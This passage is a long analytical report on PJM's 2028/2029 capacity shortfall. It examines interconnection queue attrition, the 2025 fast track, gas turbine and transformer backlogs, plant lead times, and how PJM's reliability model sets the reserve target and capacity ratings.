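| First transition group | 2018–2020 | Over 100 GW | 14.4 GW, 84 projects (February 2026) | December 2025 |
| Second transition group | 2020–2021, plus the 2025 fast track | 55 GW, 533 projects | 29.8 GW, 278 projects (February 2026) | Early 2027 |
| Cycle 1 | By April 2026 | 220 GW, 811 projects | 168.6 GW, 617 projects (September 2026) | 2028 |

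Of the more than 100 GW that applied in the first group, 40 GW entered the first phase of study and 17 GW received draft agreements, according to RMI, a clean energy research organization. By February 2026, PJM counted 14.375 GW in the last stages of negotiating and signing agreements.

Deposits did not prevent late withdrawals. PJM's *Interconnection Study Statistics* (2026) lists 96 withdrawals from the first group in the seven months before its studies began and 83 in the six months after the second decision point. Another seven projects withdrew after the agreement stage. Withdrawn projects had spent an average of 536 days in the group, so PJM was still doing a lot of work on plants that would not go ahead.

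The starting figures for the second group, including the count of 533 projects, come from GridLab's *PJM’s Queue “Progress” Is Actually a 25 GW Indictment*, a critical analysis by an energy research organization. Modo Energy's *PJM’s interconnection queue* gives a starting count of 607. Both sources count 278 projects remaining in the summer of 2026, but PJM had published that number in February and studied only 270 projects in the phase that ended in June, so the current number is probably lower.

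Cycle 1 lost almost a quarter of its proposed projects before any study began. PJM accepted 715 of the 811 applications, totaling 201.5 GW, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). By the start of the first phase, 617 remained, and PJM (2026) said it would refund the readiness deposits of withdrawn projects. Because leaving at that point cost developers little, the early drop is weak evidence of the quality of the projects that stayed.

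### What the proposed capacity would be worth

The queue figures measure installed capacity, while the auction shortfall is in accredited capacity. The second transition group shows how much difference this makes. The table applies the ratings for the 2028/2029 auction to PJM's February list, treating all the gas plants as combined-cycle and all the batteries as four-hour:

| Type | Installed capacity, MW | Rating | Accredited capacity, MW |
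|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 11,646 | 10% | 1,165 |
| Batteries | 6,416 | 59% | 3,785 |
| Gas | 5,460 | 78% | 4,259 |
| Nuclear | 1,503 | 96% | 1,443 |
| Total | 25,025 | 43% | 10,652 |

*The table leaves out 4,798 MW of wind, hybrid and other projects. The total rating is an average.*

Solar is the largest type by installed capacity but the smallest by accredited capacity. Developers have shifted toward gas, which made up 105.8 GW of the 220 GW of Cycle 1 applications in April 2026. The same calculation therefore gives Cycle 1 a higher average rating, about 68%, so the 220 GW would count as roughly 150 GW of accredited capacity even if developers built every project.

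Far fewer will reach the agreement stage. If Cycle 1 shrank as much as the first transition group did, about 31 GW would remain, worth some 21 GW of accredited capacity. The stricter entry rules could make projects more likely to reach that stage. Even 21 GW would be about three times the July 2026 shortfall, so Cycle 1 could add a great deal of supply in the 2030s. It can add very little for 2028/2029, because most developers will still need to build their plants after signing agreements in 2028.

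### Agreements that didn't lead to plants

An interconnection agreement lets a developer connect a plant to the grid but doesn't require the developer to finish building it. In February 2026, PJM counted about 57 GW of projects that had signed agreements or received offers, including the 14.4 GW from the first transition group. It counted 51 GW with signed agreements in August and 49 GW at the end of September. PJM doesn't say how much of the drop between August and September came from plants entering service and how much from cancellations.

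PJM already had a backlog of unfinished projects in June 2023, when 38 GW had signed interconnection agreements (RMI, 2023). About 65% of that capacity was in engineering and procurement, 22% was under construction, and 6% was partly running. Developers had put the remaining 7% on hold.

Since 2020, developers have also canceled signed agreements for about 24 GW of projects, including 13.5 GW of gas. At a 78% rating, the canceled gas plants would have supplied about 10,500 MW of accredited capacity, about 1.5 times the July 2026 shortfall of 6,831 MW.

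These cancellations are PJM's best evidence that permission to connect was not the only obstacle, but they don't show what the others were. Capacity prices were low for much of the period, and a plant that made sense when its developer applied could have become too expensive to build by the time the developer got a connection agreement.

PJM says it has signed agreements for 103 GW since 2020. Subtracting the 24 GW of cancellations and the 51 GW still unbuilt in August leaves about 28 GW that may have reached operation. This estimate is rough because the counts come from different months and may not cover the same projects.

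Many plants can't connect until transmission companies finish the upgrades identified in PJM's studies. The environmental group NRDC's *Unlocking the Grid* calculates that 94% of the plants that completed the first transition group face upgrades lasting three years or more. They represent 98% of the group's capacity, and almost none of it can connect before 2029. PJM is therefore only partly right when it describes projects with agreements as "free to proceed to construction" and attributes their delays to factors outside its control, such as permits and equipment.

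If so, most of the 14.4 GW from the first transition group will also arrive too late for June 2028. New supply for 2028/2029 has to come mainly from the older agreements, which make up roughly 35 of the 49 GW, and from projects that don't need major upgrades.

### More than seven years for a gas plant

Gianna Murphy and Abraham Silverman of Johns Hopkins University found that new gas projects in PJM took an average of 7.4 years from the date the developer submitted the project to the date its interconnection agreement took effect (*Natural Gas Generator and Energy Storage Timelines in PJM*, 2026). Lahvis and colleagues cite this result in their study for New Jersey's regulator.

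The sample can therefore include only gas projects that reached an agreement. The average leaves out projects that gave up after a long wait and those still waiting. It also reflects past waits, mostly under the old process and during the transition, so it doesn't predict how long Cycle 1 will take.

RMI measures a longer period, from application to the start of operation, for all types of plants. Its average rose from less than two years in 2008 to more than eight in 2025. RMI's average and the 7.4-year average cover different projects, so the difference between them is not the time needed to build a gas plant.

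Because of these long waits, most plants able to run by June 2027 applied between 2015 and 2021, by PJM's estimate. PJM cites these dates as evidence that the shortage reflects old market conditions. The dates also support PJM's critics, because if a plant opening in 2027 had to apply at least six years earlier, the slow process is one reason old market conditions still determine today's supply.

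### The 2025 fast track

In late 2024, PJM proposed the Reliability Resource Initiative, a one-time exception that would let up to 50 projects join the second transition group without having applied in 2020 or 2021. FERC approved the plan on February 11, 2025, and developers had until March 14 to apply. They submitted 94 projects totaling 26.6 GW, according to PJM's *Reliability Resource Initiative Draws 94 Applications* (2025).

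PJM scored the projects mainly on their accredited capacity and how soon they could start. It also considered their ratings and gave some credit for locations that needed power most. Utility regulators, the market monitor and electric utilities supported the plan, Utility Dive reported. Renewable energy developers and the Sierra Club opposed it. FERC accepted the limit on the number of projects partly because adding more could have delayed every project already in the group.

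A tie for last place brought the number selected to 51. Of these, 39 were upgrades to existing plants, mostly gas, and 12 were new plants: six gas, five battery and one nuclear. PJM has published several totals for the program:

- The 51 projects had 11,793 MW of installed capacity.
- The same projects had 9,361 MW of accredited capacity, which is the source of PJM's headline figure of "more than 9,300 MW".
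- By February 2026, PJM counted 41 projects with 7,897 MW, without saying which unit it was using.

The first two figures, from PJM (2025), imply an average rating of 79%. This is much higher than the average for the second transition group as a whole because PJM favored gas and nuclear plants.

The 7,897 MW is almost certainly installed capacity. PJM's February report lists 5,460 MW of gas and 1,503 MW of nuclear in the entire second transition group, which includes the fast track. Even if all of this came from the fast track, and every battery selected in 2025 was still in it, the accredited total would be about 7,100 MW, which is less than 7,897 MW. At the original average rating, 7,897 MW of installed capacity equals about 6,300 MW of accredited capacity. The program has therefore lost about a third of its accredited capacity since May 2025.

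In 2026, Advanced Power Services, one of the remaining developers, asked for permission to change its $2 billion gas project because of a backlog in turbine orders. PJM objected that an exception would be unfair to other developers (Howland 2026, *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*). FERC refused the request in July because granting it could harm other projects (Howland 2026, *FERC denies waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in PJM's fast-track review*).

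PJM expected 90% of the original projects to be running by 2030 and all of them by 2031. The 90% is a share of the number of projects, which vary widely in size. The upgrades averaged 64 MW each, while the new gas plants averaged about 1,020 MW. If the last five projects to start running were all average-sized new gas plants, they would account for 43% of the program's original installed capacity.

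Some of the smaller upgrades may be ready by June 2028, but PJM's published dates don't show how many. A newer program, the Expedited Interconnection Track, won't help by then. It opened on July 31, 2026, for large projects that have a state's backing and can start operating within three years. In October, PJM accepted the first three projects, two batteries and a gas plant upgrade with a combined installed capacity of more than 2,100 MW. It expects them to start operating in mid-2029 (PJM, 2026).

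### How much of the shortage the queue explains

PJM says its reforms have worked and that the bottleneck "has now moved downstream". It accepts that the old queue was a primary source of delay. But in its May 2026 market report, quoted by Lahvis and colleagues, PJM argued that data center demand grew so quickly that supply would have fallen behind "even if all regulatory and market processes had operated flawlessly".

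That argument is reasonable for plants proposed in response to the data center boom. PJM's forecast first showed steep growth in January 2024, and few large plants proposed after that could have opened by 2027. The argument is much less convincing for plants proposed earlier. Developers in the first transition group applied between 2018 and 2020. Even with five years from application to operation, their plants would have opened between 2023 and 2025, but the developers didn't get their agreements until around the end of 2025.

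GridLab makes a similar case about the second transition group, which lost 255 projects and 25 GW. It argues that years of land payments, rising interest rates and higher equipment costs drove out viable projects along with speculative ones. It also says that more than 1 GW of projects that needed no grid upgrades could have connected six years ago. The evidence for that claim is weak. Whether PJM finds that a project needs upgrades depends on the state of the grid and on which other projects are still in the group, so a project that needs none in 2026 might have needed some in 2020.

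Comparing the 25 GW with the shortfall also requires converting it to accredited capacity, which would be about 2.5 GW if the 25 GW were all solar and nearly 15 GW if it were all four-hour batteries.

Two studies estimate how much the delay cost customers. GridLab commissioned Aurora Energy Research to model the 2026/2027 auction as if developers had built 10% of the land-based renewable and battery projects in the queue. In the model, the price was $254 per megawatt-day instead of the actual $329.17, and the total cost was $3.5 billion lower. Grid Strategies' *Penny wise and pound foolish* estimates that faster connections and better transmission planning together could have saved customers up to $7 billion in the 2025/2026 auction, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the queue.

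Both results are plausible, but like the monitor's recalculated auctions, they may overlap with the effects of other causes. They also depend on developers building the plants once they had permission, and the 24 GW of canceled agreements is a reason to doubt that many would have. Capacity prices were so low before July 2024 that a faster queue might have led to more agreements but not nearly as many more plants.

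A rough calculation suggests that the delay was still important. If the 14,375 MW in the first transition group had the same average rating as the second group's capacity, it would provide about 6,100 MW of accredited capacity, or nearly 90% of the July 2026 shortfall. The true figure may well be lower, because the second group's average includes the fast-track gas plants. But some projects that withdrew might have survived a shorter wait.

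The critics therefore better explain why so little new supply was ready for the auctions of 2024 through 2026. PJM's account fits the next few years better, because most plants that could open by mid-2028 already have their agreements and faster studies would not help them. Grid upgrades are the main exception.

The queue could still limit supply after that. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, writing for a group of corporate energy buyers, argues that PJM's proposed "mega queue" would slow the connection of both plants and customers. (The market monitor's idea of making data centers wait for capacity is a different proposal.)

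The recent closure of the queue will also have effects well beyond 2028. When the capacity price jumped in July 2024, PJM wasn't reviewing new applications. Apart from the fast track, which accepted applications for about a month in early 2025, developers' first chance to respond was the window that closed in April 2026, and agreements for those projects are expected in 2028. Developers who order turbines while PJM studies their projects may lose little time, but many would rather not commit that much money before they know what connecting will cost. Turbines take three to four years to arrive, so the plants of developers who wait are unlikely to run before the early 2030s.

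## Developer and manufacturer reports: permits, turbines and construction costs

At the end of September 2026, developers in PJM held signed interconnection agreements for about 49 GW of unfinished plants. Those plants may still need permits, financing, equipment or grid upgrades before they can run. For a large gas plant, the longest wait is now usually for the turbine. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, the manufacturer with the largest backlog, sold delivery slots for 2032 in the third quarter of 2026.

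### From agreement to operation

A developer has to complete seven steps, though not strictly in this order:

1. **Site control:** The developer buys or leases the land, or pays for an option on it. PJM asks for proof before it studies a project, so most of this work comes before the agreement.
2. **Permits:** A gas plant needs an air permit and usually a state's approval. A solar farm often depends on a county or township zoning board.
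3. **Financing:** Lenders generally want to see the permits, the interconnection agreement and some evidence of future income.
4. **Equipment:** The developer orders turbines, solar panels or batteries, along with the transformers that raise the plant's voltage to the grid's.
5. **Grid upgrades:** The local transmission company builds whatever PJM's studies called for.
6. **Construction:** Contractors lay foundations, install the equipment and wire it together.
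7. **Testing:** Engineers connect the plant to the grid and run it at rising output before it enters service.

| Step | Gas plant | Solar farm | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and permits, including the site | 3.5 years or more | 2–8 years | 2–8 years |
| Financing | Several months to a year | Several months to a year | Several months to a year |
| Turbine delivery | 3–5 years or more | None | None |
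| Delivery of a large transformer | 3–4 years | 3–4 years | 3–4 years |
| Grid upgrades, if needed | Often 3 years or more | Often 3 years or more | Often 3 years or more |
| Construction | 2–3 years | 1–2 years | About 1 year |
| Testing | Several months | Weeks to months | Weeks to months |

*Financing, construction and testing times are rules of thumb. The transformer times are PJM's for gas plants, and smaller units may arrive sooner.*

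The planning and permitting times come from Lahvis and colleagues, who give a single range for solar, wind and batteries. Batteries probably fall toward the short end because they take up little land.

The steps overlap, since a contractor can pour foundations while a factory builds the turbine, so adding up a column would overstate the total lead time. Lahvis and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy of 40 months in total for a simple gas turbine plant and 40 to 54 months for a combined-cycle plant. They also cite GridLab's 2025 review of utility plans, in which new combined-cycle plants often could not start before 2030, which implies a lead time of 60 months or more.

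PJM found that the schedule for its reference plant had grown from 24 months to 44 months. These estimates don't all start from the same point, but every recent one is longer than the three years' notice PJM's base auctions provide when held on time.

### Why developers asked for more time

An interconnection agreement sets dates for steps such as obtaining permits and starting construction. Since 2023, PJM has recorded the causes when those dates change. Permitting accounted for 29% of the causes through 2025, and supply chains for 23%.

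The other 48% had other causes, which PJM doesn't explain individually. PJM focuses on permits and supply chains, and argues that supply chain problems affect every category. It also distinguishes late material for the developer's own plant from late material for the transmission company's upgrades, but the 23% probably combines the two.

Lahvis and colleagues describe the 29% as a share of the projects that asked for more time, but PJM describes it as a share of causes. A solar farm that changed its dates three times during one zoning dispute could count three times. The percentages also are not weighted by project size, so a delay at a 20 MW solar farm may count as much as one at a 1,000 MW gas plant.

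The recorded causes also depend on what developers tell PJM. A developer seeking an extension has good reason to mention a slow county board and less reason to mention a lender who backed out. The records omit projects whose developers gave up without asking for more time. They are decent evidence that permits and equipment often cause delays, but they don't show how many megawatts either one has kept off the grid.

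PJM claims the main obstacles are outside its control. The figures support this more strongly for zoning disputes than for late transmission upgrades, which PJM's own member companies build.

### Local opposition to solar and wind

PJM considers local zoning bans and permit denials the main obstacle to new renewable plants. It cites a finding by Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law that developers cancel at least 30% of large wind and solar projects during siting, largely because of restrictive local rules and community opposition.

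The Sabin Center's figure is not specific to PJM's region. PJM calls the problem "particularly acute" there and cites the research firm Cleanview, which counted 1,891 power projects that developers canceled in 2025. But a count of cancellations doesn't separate local opposition from other causes, such as high interest rates or expensive grid upgrades.

Opposition to solar also has a limited effect on the capacity shortfall. The second transition group in PJM's queue had 11,646 MW of solar in February 2026. If local opposition stopped 30% of it, the loss in accredited capacity at the 2028/2029 rating would be:

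11,646 MW × 30% × 10% ≈ 350 MW

This is about 5% of the July 2026 shortfall. The region would lose much more in energy, since those solar farms would have produced cheap power for thousands of sunny hours a year. Blocking a four-hour battery removes almost six times as much capacity per megawatt as blocking solar.

### The gas turbine shortage

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the world's large gas turbines. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie that global orders had reached 110 GW by the end of 2025, while factories could make only 60 to 70 GW.

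An executive at Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global in June 2026 that annual demand for gas-fired capacity had passed 100 GW, compared with an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic. Causes of the increase include data centers, Middle Eastern countries' switch from oil to gas, and the replacement of coal plants in both those countries and the United States.

Customers can pay a fee to reserve a place on the turbine production line before placing a firm order. S&P Global reported that Siemens Energy aims to turn its reservations into orders within 6 to 12 months on average, and that some customers pay extra for faster delivery. A developer in PJM therefore has to put money down years before its plant can earn revenue.

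The companies' latest figures describe a long line:

| Manufacturer | Backlog | Signed in the quarter | Shipped in the quarter | Delivery dates under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova (September 2026) | 122 GW, including reservations | 11 GW | 5 GW | Up to 2032 |
| Siemens Energy (June 2026) | 69 GW of orders | 15 GW | 6 GW | Mostly 2029 and 2030 |
| Mitsubishi (mid-2026) | 35 GW, large turbines only | Not listed | Not listed | About five years ahead |

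*The companies count their backlogs differently, so the totals are not directly comparable.*

The Mitsubishi backlog comes from Jaffe (2026), and *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) provides the Siemens Energy figures. Siemens Energy would need almost three years to fill its orders at its recent pace of 6 GW a quarter, which fits the lead time of three years or more that its executives gave in August. GE Vernova would need about six years at 5 GW a quarter.

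During 2026, GE Vernova's gas turbine orders quickly extended to later delivery dates. At an investor conference, the company said it had 100 GW under contract, mostly for delivery through 2030 (GE Vernova, 2026). By July it was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*), and it made its first sales for 2032 in the following months. Some earlier slots may still be open, since customers can choose later dates to suit their own projects.

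Siemens Energy had more slots available. Its chief executive, Christian Bruch, said that talks with customers were about 2029 and 2030 and that there had been "some slots for 2028", Enlit reported.

New orders have started to slow. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, reported that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors about the slowdown in October. The company signed 11 GW in the third quarter, down from 20 GW in the second. It still signed more than twice as much as it shipped, so its queue of orders grew.

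Manufacturers benefit from emphasizing scarcity, because customers who fear a long wait will pay more. The shipment and backlog figures are better evidence than executives' descriptions of the market, and they support the same conclusion. Reservations are the least certain of these figures, since a customer can still decide not to place a firm order. If many customers decided not to order, production slots would open earlier than the published dates suggest.

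### Why manufacturers didn't expand sooner

Lahvis and colleagues report that all three turbine makers plan to raise production but remain cautious, because they doubt that demand will last and don't want to repeat earlier cycles of overinvestment. A factory that opens just as data center growth slows could sit half empty for years. PJM's developers face much the same risk if they build for forecast load that doesn't arrive.

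GE Vernova, however, has raised its turbine production target. In October 2025, it was working toward 20 GW a year and saw no justification for going further, according to Utility Dive. By August 2026, it planned to reach 30 GW a year by 2030, Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reported. The 5 GW it shipped in the third quarter equals an annual rate of 20 GW, the earlier target.

The extra turbine output will come too late for 2028, and it must also supply buyers worldwide. GE Vernova sells gas turbines in 25 countries, and Ehsan reports that only about a fifth of its roughly 100 customers want them for data centers. That share understates data centers' influence because utilities also buy turbines to supply data centers.

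Other suppliers may ease the turbine backlog a little. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the US market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). But a developer in PJM can't always change a project to get around the backlog, as Advanced Power Services found when FERC refused its request.

### Transformers and circuit breakers

Transformer shortages can delay even plants that don't use gas turbines. PJM reports that delivery of the large transformers that connect power plants to the grid used to take 18 months and now takes nearly three to four years. Transmission companies need transformers for grid upgrades too, so a shortage can delay both a plant's own connection and the upgrades it depends on.

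Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer manufacturing capacity by 50% by 2030. GE Vernova has agreed to buy Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage equipment, for $9 billion, but the purchase won't by itself increase equipment production.

New plants and substations also need high-voltage circuit breakers, which cut off the current during a fault. PJM's February report gives no delivery time for them, so it is hard to judge how often breakers, rather than transformers, delay projects.

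### The rising cost of a gas plant

Lahvis and colleagues trace a steep rise in the cost of combined-cycle plants:

| Estimate | Cost per kilowatt | Cost of a 1,000 MW plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plants due in 2026 and 2027 | $1,116–$1,427 | $1.1–$1.4 billion |
| Plants due later, as of 2025 | $2,000 or more | $2 billion or more |
| Early 2026 | About $3,000 | About $3 billion |

The $3,000 figure is the least certain. It comes from EPRI, an electricity research institute, which described an increase in "average gas turbine prices" from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. Lahvis and colleagues treat the figure as the cost of a whole plant, which is almost certainly right because whole plants cost about $2,000 per kilowatt in 2025 and the turbine is only one part. In October 2025, Strazik described an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for US orders as a practical illustration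 of the market.

Turbine prices alone don't explain the increase. GE Vernova expects the average price per kilowatt of its 2026 gas orders to be about 50% higher than in 2025. If the turbine made up a third of the cost of a plant at $2,000 per kilowatt, or about $667, a 50% increase would add about $333 per kilowatt, which is only a third of the increase from $2,000 to $3,000.

Materials and skilled labor have also become scarce. Longer schedules increase interest costs, because the developer borrows money years before the plant earns anything. PJM describes a new gas plant as a $2.5 billion investment over roughly five years.

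Plants ordered in 2026 will carry these higher costs into the 2030s. Plants that open by 2028 mostly have older, cheaper turbines, so high equipment prices are a weak explanation for the shortage in 2028, and delivery dates matter more.

### A gas plant ordered in July 2026

In a hypothetical best case, a developer orders a turbine in July 2026, after seeing that month's auction result. The plant already has an interconnection agreement, permits, financing and a prepared site, and it needs no grid upgrades. Installing and testing the turbine is assumed to take a year after delivery.

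| Event | Three-year wait for the turbine | Five-year wait for the turbine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer orders the turbine | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| 2028/2029 delivery year begins | June 2028 | June 2028 |
| 2028/2029 delivery year ends | May 2029 | May 2029 |
| Turbine arrives | July 2029 | July 2031 |
| Plant starts running | July 2030 | July 2032 |

Siemens Energy offers turbines with a wait of at least three years, and Mitsubishi Power estimates a five-year wait. Even with a three-year wait, the turbine would arrive after the 2028/2029 delivery year had ended.

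A leftover 2028 turbine delivery slot probably wouldn't get the plant running in time. If the turbine arrived in January 2028, the developer would have five months to install and test it. That might be enough for a small, simple plant, but not for a large combined-cycle one.

The delayed auction gave developers too little notice to build a plant in time, even on PJM's old 24-month schedule. A plant ordered in July 2026 would have opened in July 2028, a month late.

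To finish a plant by June 2028, a developer with a 44-month schedule would have had to start by October 2024, about three months after the first big jump in capacity prices. With a 60-month schedule, the developer would have had to start by June 2023, when prices were still low.

Some developers reserved turbines early, so a firm order announced in 2026 may have an earlier delivery date than a new customer could get. These developers are exceptions to the timeline, but they reserved their turbines before the July 2026 auction, so a higher price in that auction could not have increased their number.

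### What can be ready by June 2028

The amount of new capacity needed to fill the July 2026 shortfall depends heavily on its type:

| Type | Installed capacity needed to supply 6,831 MW of accredited capacity |
|---|---|
| Gas, combined cycle | 8,758 MW |
| Batteries, 4 hours | 11,578 MW |
| Solar | 68,313 MW |

Any new large gas plants will have to be ones already under construction. Few new plants of any type appeared in the July 2026 auction. Some developers may have held projects back, but there is no sign that these total several thousand megawatts.

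Upgrades to existing plants are faster because the site, the grid connection and many of the permits are already in place. An owner may be able to replace parts inside a turbine instead of buying a new one. The 39 upgrades that PJM chose for its 2025 fast track averaged 64 MW each. If all 39 opened by June 2028 and received the capacity rating of a combined-cycle gas plant, they would supply about 1,950 MW of accredited capacity, less than a third of the shortfall. The actual amount will probably be lower, because some fast-track projects have dropped out and others will open after that date.

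Solar farms are quick to build once they have permits, but with a capacity rating of 10%, they can't fill much of the gap. They are more useful for holding down energy costs on summer days.

Batteries have the best combination of speed and accredited capacity. Those in the second transition group would provide about 3,785 MW of that capacity, more than half the shortfall. If PJM finishes its studies early in 2027, developers will have a little over a year before June 2028, roughly enough time to build a battery. But they can finish in time only if they have already ordered their transformers and their sites don't need major grid upgrades. If upgrades for the second group take as long as those NRDC found in the first, most of its batteries will also miss 2028.

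## Reliability models: how the size of the shortfall is calculated

Ending the 2028/2029 shortfall would take 6,831 MW of accredited capacity, a figure that comes partly from a computer model. PJM can count the capacity it secured in July 2026, but it has to simulate how much it needs, and the same simulation determines how many megawatts PJM credits to each plant.

### From weather records to a reserve target

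In its October 2025 reserve study, PJM (2025) explains how it set the target for 2027/2028:

1. Forecasters estimate hourly demand under the weather of each of 31 past years. They also shift each year's weather by up to six days in either direction, because a cold snap that arrived on a Saturday could just as well have come on a Tuesday. This gives 31 × 13 = 403 versions of the year.
2. For each simulated day, the model picks a real day since June 2012 with similar temperature and humidity, and copies that day's plant failures and its wind and solar output. If gas plants failed together on the real day, they also fail together in the simulation. PJM repeats this 100 times, which is how it arrives at 40,300 simulated years.
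3. The model compares supply with demand hour by hour. When other plants fall short, it calls on demand response and then on batteries, which can run down.
4. PJM scales demand up or down until shortages occur on an average of 0.1 days a year.
5. It then compares the fleet's installed capacity with the peak demand the fleet could serve at that level of risk.

For 2028/2029, PJM repeated the calculation with another year of weather and a newer demand forecast. PJM's *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)* (2026) lists a fleet of 196,871 MW that could serve a peak of 162,063 MW:

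196,871 MW ÷ 162,063 MW = 1.215, a reserve of 21.5%

21.5% − 1.5% = 20.0%

The 1.5% is a fixed allowance of about 2,500 MW for emergency help from neighboring grids, which PJM uses instead of simulating those grids. A storm that hit PJM and its neighbors together could leave the neighbors with less power to spare. The model also leaves out transmission limits inside the region, so it can't detect a local shortage caused by an overloaded line.

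Each type of plant then gets a rating that reflects how it performs in "critical hours", when a little more supply would reduce a shortage. *E3 Evaluation of the PJM ELCC/RRS Model* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a consulting firm that PJM hired to review the model, checked these ratings for the 2027/2028 auction. In critical hours, sun-tracking solar panels had an average of 8% of their capacity available, and four-hour batteries had 58%. Both figures matched PJM's ratings.

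### Why winter storms dominate

PJM's results for a region that exactly meets the 2028/2029 target show how much worse the winter shortages are:

| | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shortage days | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| Share of shortage hours | 76.6% | 23.4% |
| Share of unmet demand | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Average length of a shortage | 4.4 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Average size of a shortage | 6,070 MW | 2,160 MW |

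*Winter runs from November through April. The last two rows are calculated from PJM's totals.*

Batteries lose credit because winter shortages are long. A four-hour battery, for example, is empty for the last hour of a five-hour shortage. Solar panels generate little power during winter peaks at dawn. Gas turbines that can't switch to oil when gas runs short are rated at 67%, compared with 79% for those that can.

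A PJM executive told Power Magazine that round-the-clock demand from data centers had "shifted our risk into the winter period even more".

PJM has little data on how power plants perform in extreme cold. Its coldest group of days includes 18 since 1993, but only seven since June 2012, when its plant performance records begin. The model draws on those seven days equally, so a single bad day determines the plant failures on about a seventh of the model's coldest days.

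Ratings can therefore change a good deal from one auction to the next:

| Rating | 2026/2027 | 2027/2028 | 2028/2029 | 2029/2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine, gas only | 60% | 61% | 67% | 59% |
| Gas, combined cycle | 74% | 74% | 78% | 75% |
| Battery, 4 hours | 50% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Solar, panels that follow the sun | 11% | 8% | 10% | 7% |

A plant's rating can rise without the plant becoming more reliable. Batteries gained eight points for 2027/2028 mainly because PJM's new round-the-clock rule for demand response meant that demand response could be used for longer in the model, and batteries could be saved for the worst hours.

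Gas plants received more credit in the next auction partly because summer's share of the shortfall risk grew. Owners had announced the retirement of coal and gas units that ran well on hot evenings, and the new solar farms replacing them produce less at that hour. PJM always adjusts the total risk to 0.1 days a year, so when summer's share grows, winter's share shrinks, and plants that perform poorly in winter, such as gas plants, get more credit.

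### How the target rose to 20%

The reserve target was 14.7% for 2021/2022. It rose to 17.8% for 2025/2026, when PJM switched to its current method of modeling risk, and then to 19.1% and 20.0% in the next two auctions. Part of the increase to 17.8% probably reflects the risk of many plants failing at once, which the older method had mostly missed.

PJM has given different reasons for the increase from 19.1% to 20.0%. PJM's *FPR, IRM, & ELCC for 27/28 BRA* (2025), a July presentation, attributed it to higher winter demand. In the fuller October study, higher winter demand added only 0.2 points. Changes in the fleet, mainly new solar farms, added 1.2 points, and the new demand response rule subtracted 0.5.

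Adding solar raises the reserve target without making the grid less reliable. Suppose 120 MW of plants can reliably serve a peak of 100 MW, so the reserve is 20%. A developer then adds 10 MW of solar with a rating of 10%, which lets the grid serve about 101 MW. Installed capacity is now 130 MW, and the reserve needed for the same reliability rises to 29%. A rising target is therefore weak evidence that PJM has become more cautious.

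In October 2025, PJM projected that the target would rise to 22.5% for 2029/2030 and 32.7% for 2035/2036. These projections depend on a vendor's guess about which plants will open and close. The requirement PJM has since set for 2029/2030 implies a target of about 20.4%.

### What a lower target would do to the gap

In installed capacity, the 2028/2029 shortfall is 8,716 MW. If the target were 18% instead of 20%, the calculation would be:

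165,953.5 MW × 2% = 3,319 MW

8,716 MW − 3,319 MW = 5,397 MW

The gap would have shrunk by more than a third, but the auction price would still have been at the cap. With the ratings unchanged, the price would have fallen only if the target had been below about 15.9%.

This calculation changes the target and nothing else. In practice, whatever lowers the target usually changes the ratings as well. If PJM found that its plants were more dependable than it had thought, the target might fall to 18% while the fleet's average rating rose from 78.3% to 80%. The requirement would then go up slightly:

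165,953.5 MW × 1.18 × 0.80 = 156,660 MW

The same plants would also be credited with more capacity, about 152,340 MW instead of 149,182 MW, leaving a shortfall of about 4,320 MW of accredited capacity. The shortage would not have grown, even though the requirement would be higher.

PJM ran a similar test on its own figures. It kept the fleet and the peak forecast from 2027/2028 and applied the 2028/2029 ratings. Supply and the requirement both rose by 2,315 MW, and the balance between them changed by 1 MW.

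### The $12 billion criticism

In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers about $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose energy team spent six months reconstructing the model.

They argue that PJM undercounts its existing plants by about 3.8 GW, for two reasons. Turbines produce more power in cold, dense air, but PJM limits them to their summer ratings all year. Owners have protected their plants against freezing since Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, but PJM's model still gives older failures full weight.

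Nearly all of the $12 billion comes from two auctions: $6.7 billion from 2025/2026 and $4.9 billion from 2026/2027. Supply was so tight in both that a small correction could have changed the price a lot. SemiAnalysis calculates that, with the correction, PJM would have bought only 14 MW less capacity for 2025/2026. The $12 billion estimate overlaps with the $9.3 billion that the market monitor attributes to data centers in that auction.

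The argument is much weaker as an explanation of current prices. An extra 3.8 GW in either of the last two auctions would have raised supply to about 98% of the requirement, still too little to lower the price.

SemiAnalysis's rebuilt model is also hard to check. The firm published its results and a general account of the two errors, but the detailed method is in an annex for paying subscribers. Only clients of its Energy Model, a product that forecasts the US grid and tracks power orders for data centers, can use the live version of the rebuilt model. The firm has a commercial interest in persuading readers that PJM's own model is unreliable.

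The E3 review is a partial test, since its consultants had access to PJM's code and data. They agreed that PJM leaves out winter capability, which they estimated at about 8,000 MW. They also found a problem that makes the grid look safer than it is. When PJM shifts a cold day's weather to another date, the model adjusts demand for the cold but still bases plant failures on the new date's original weather, so a freezing day can be modeled with the plant performance of a mild one.

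| Change to the model | Effect on the reserve target |
|---|---|
| Count plants' extra winter capability | About 1 point lower |
| Match plant failures to the shifted weather | 3.3 points higher |
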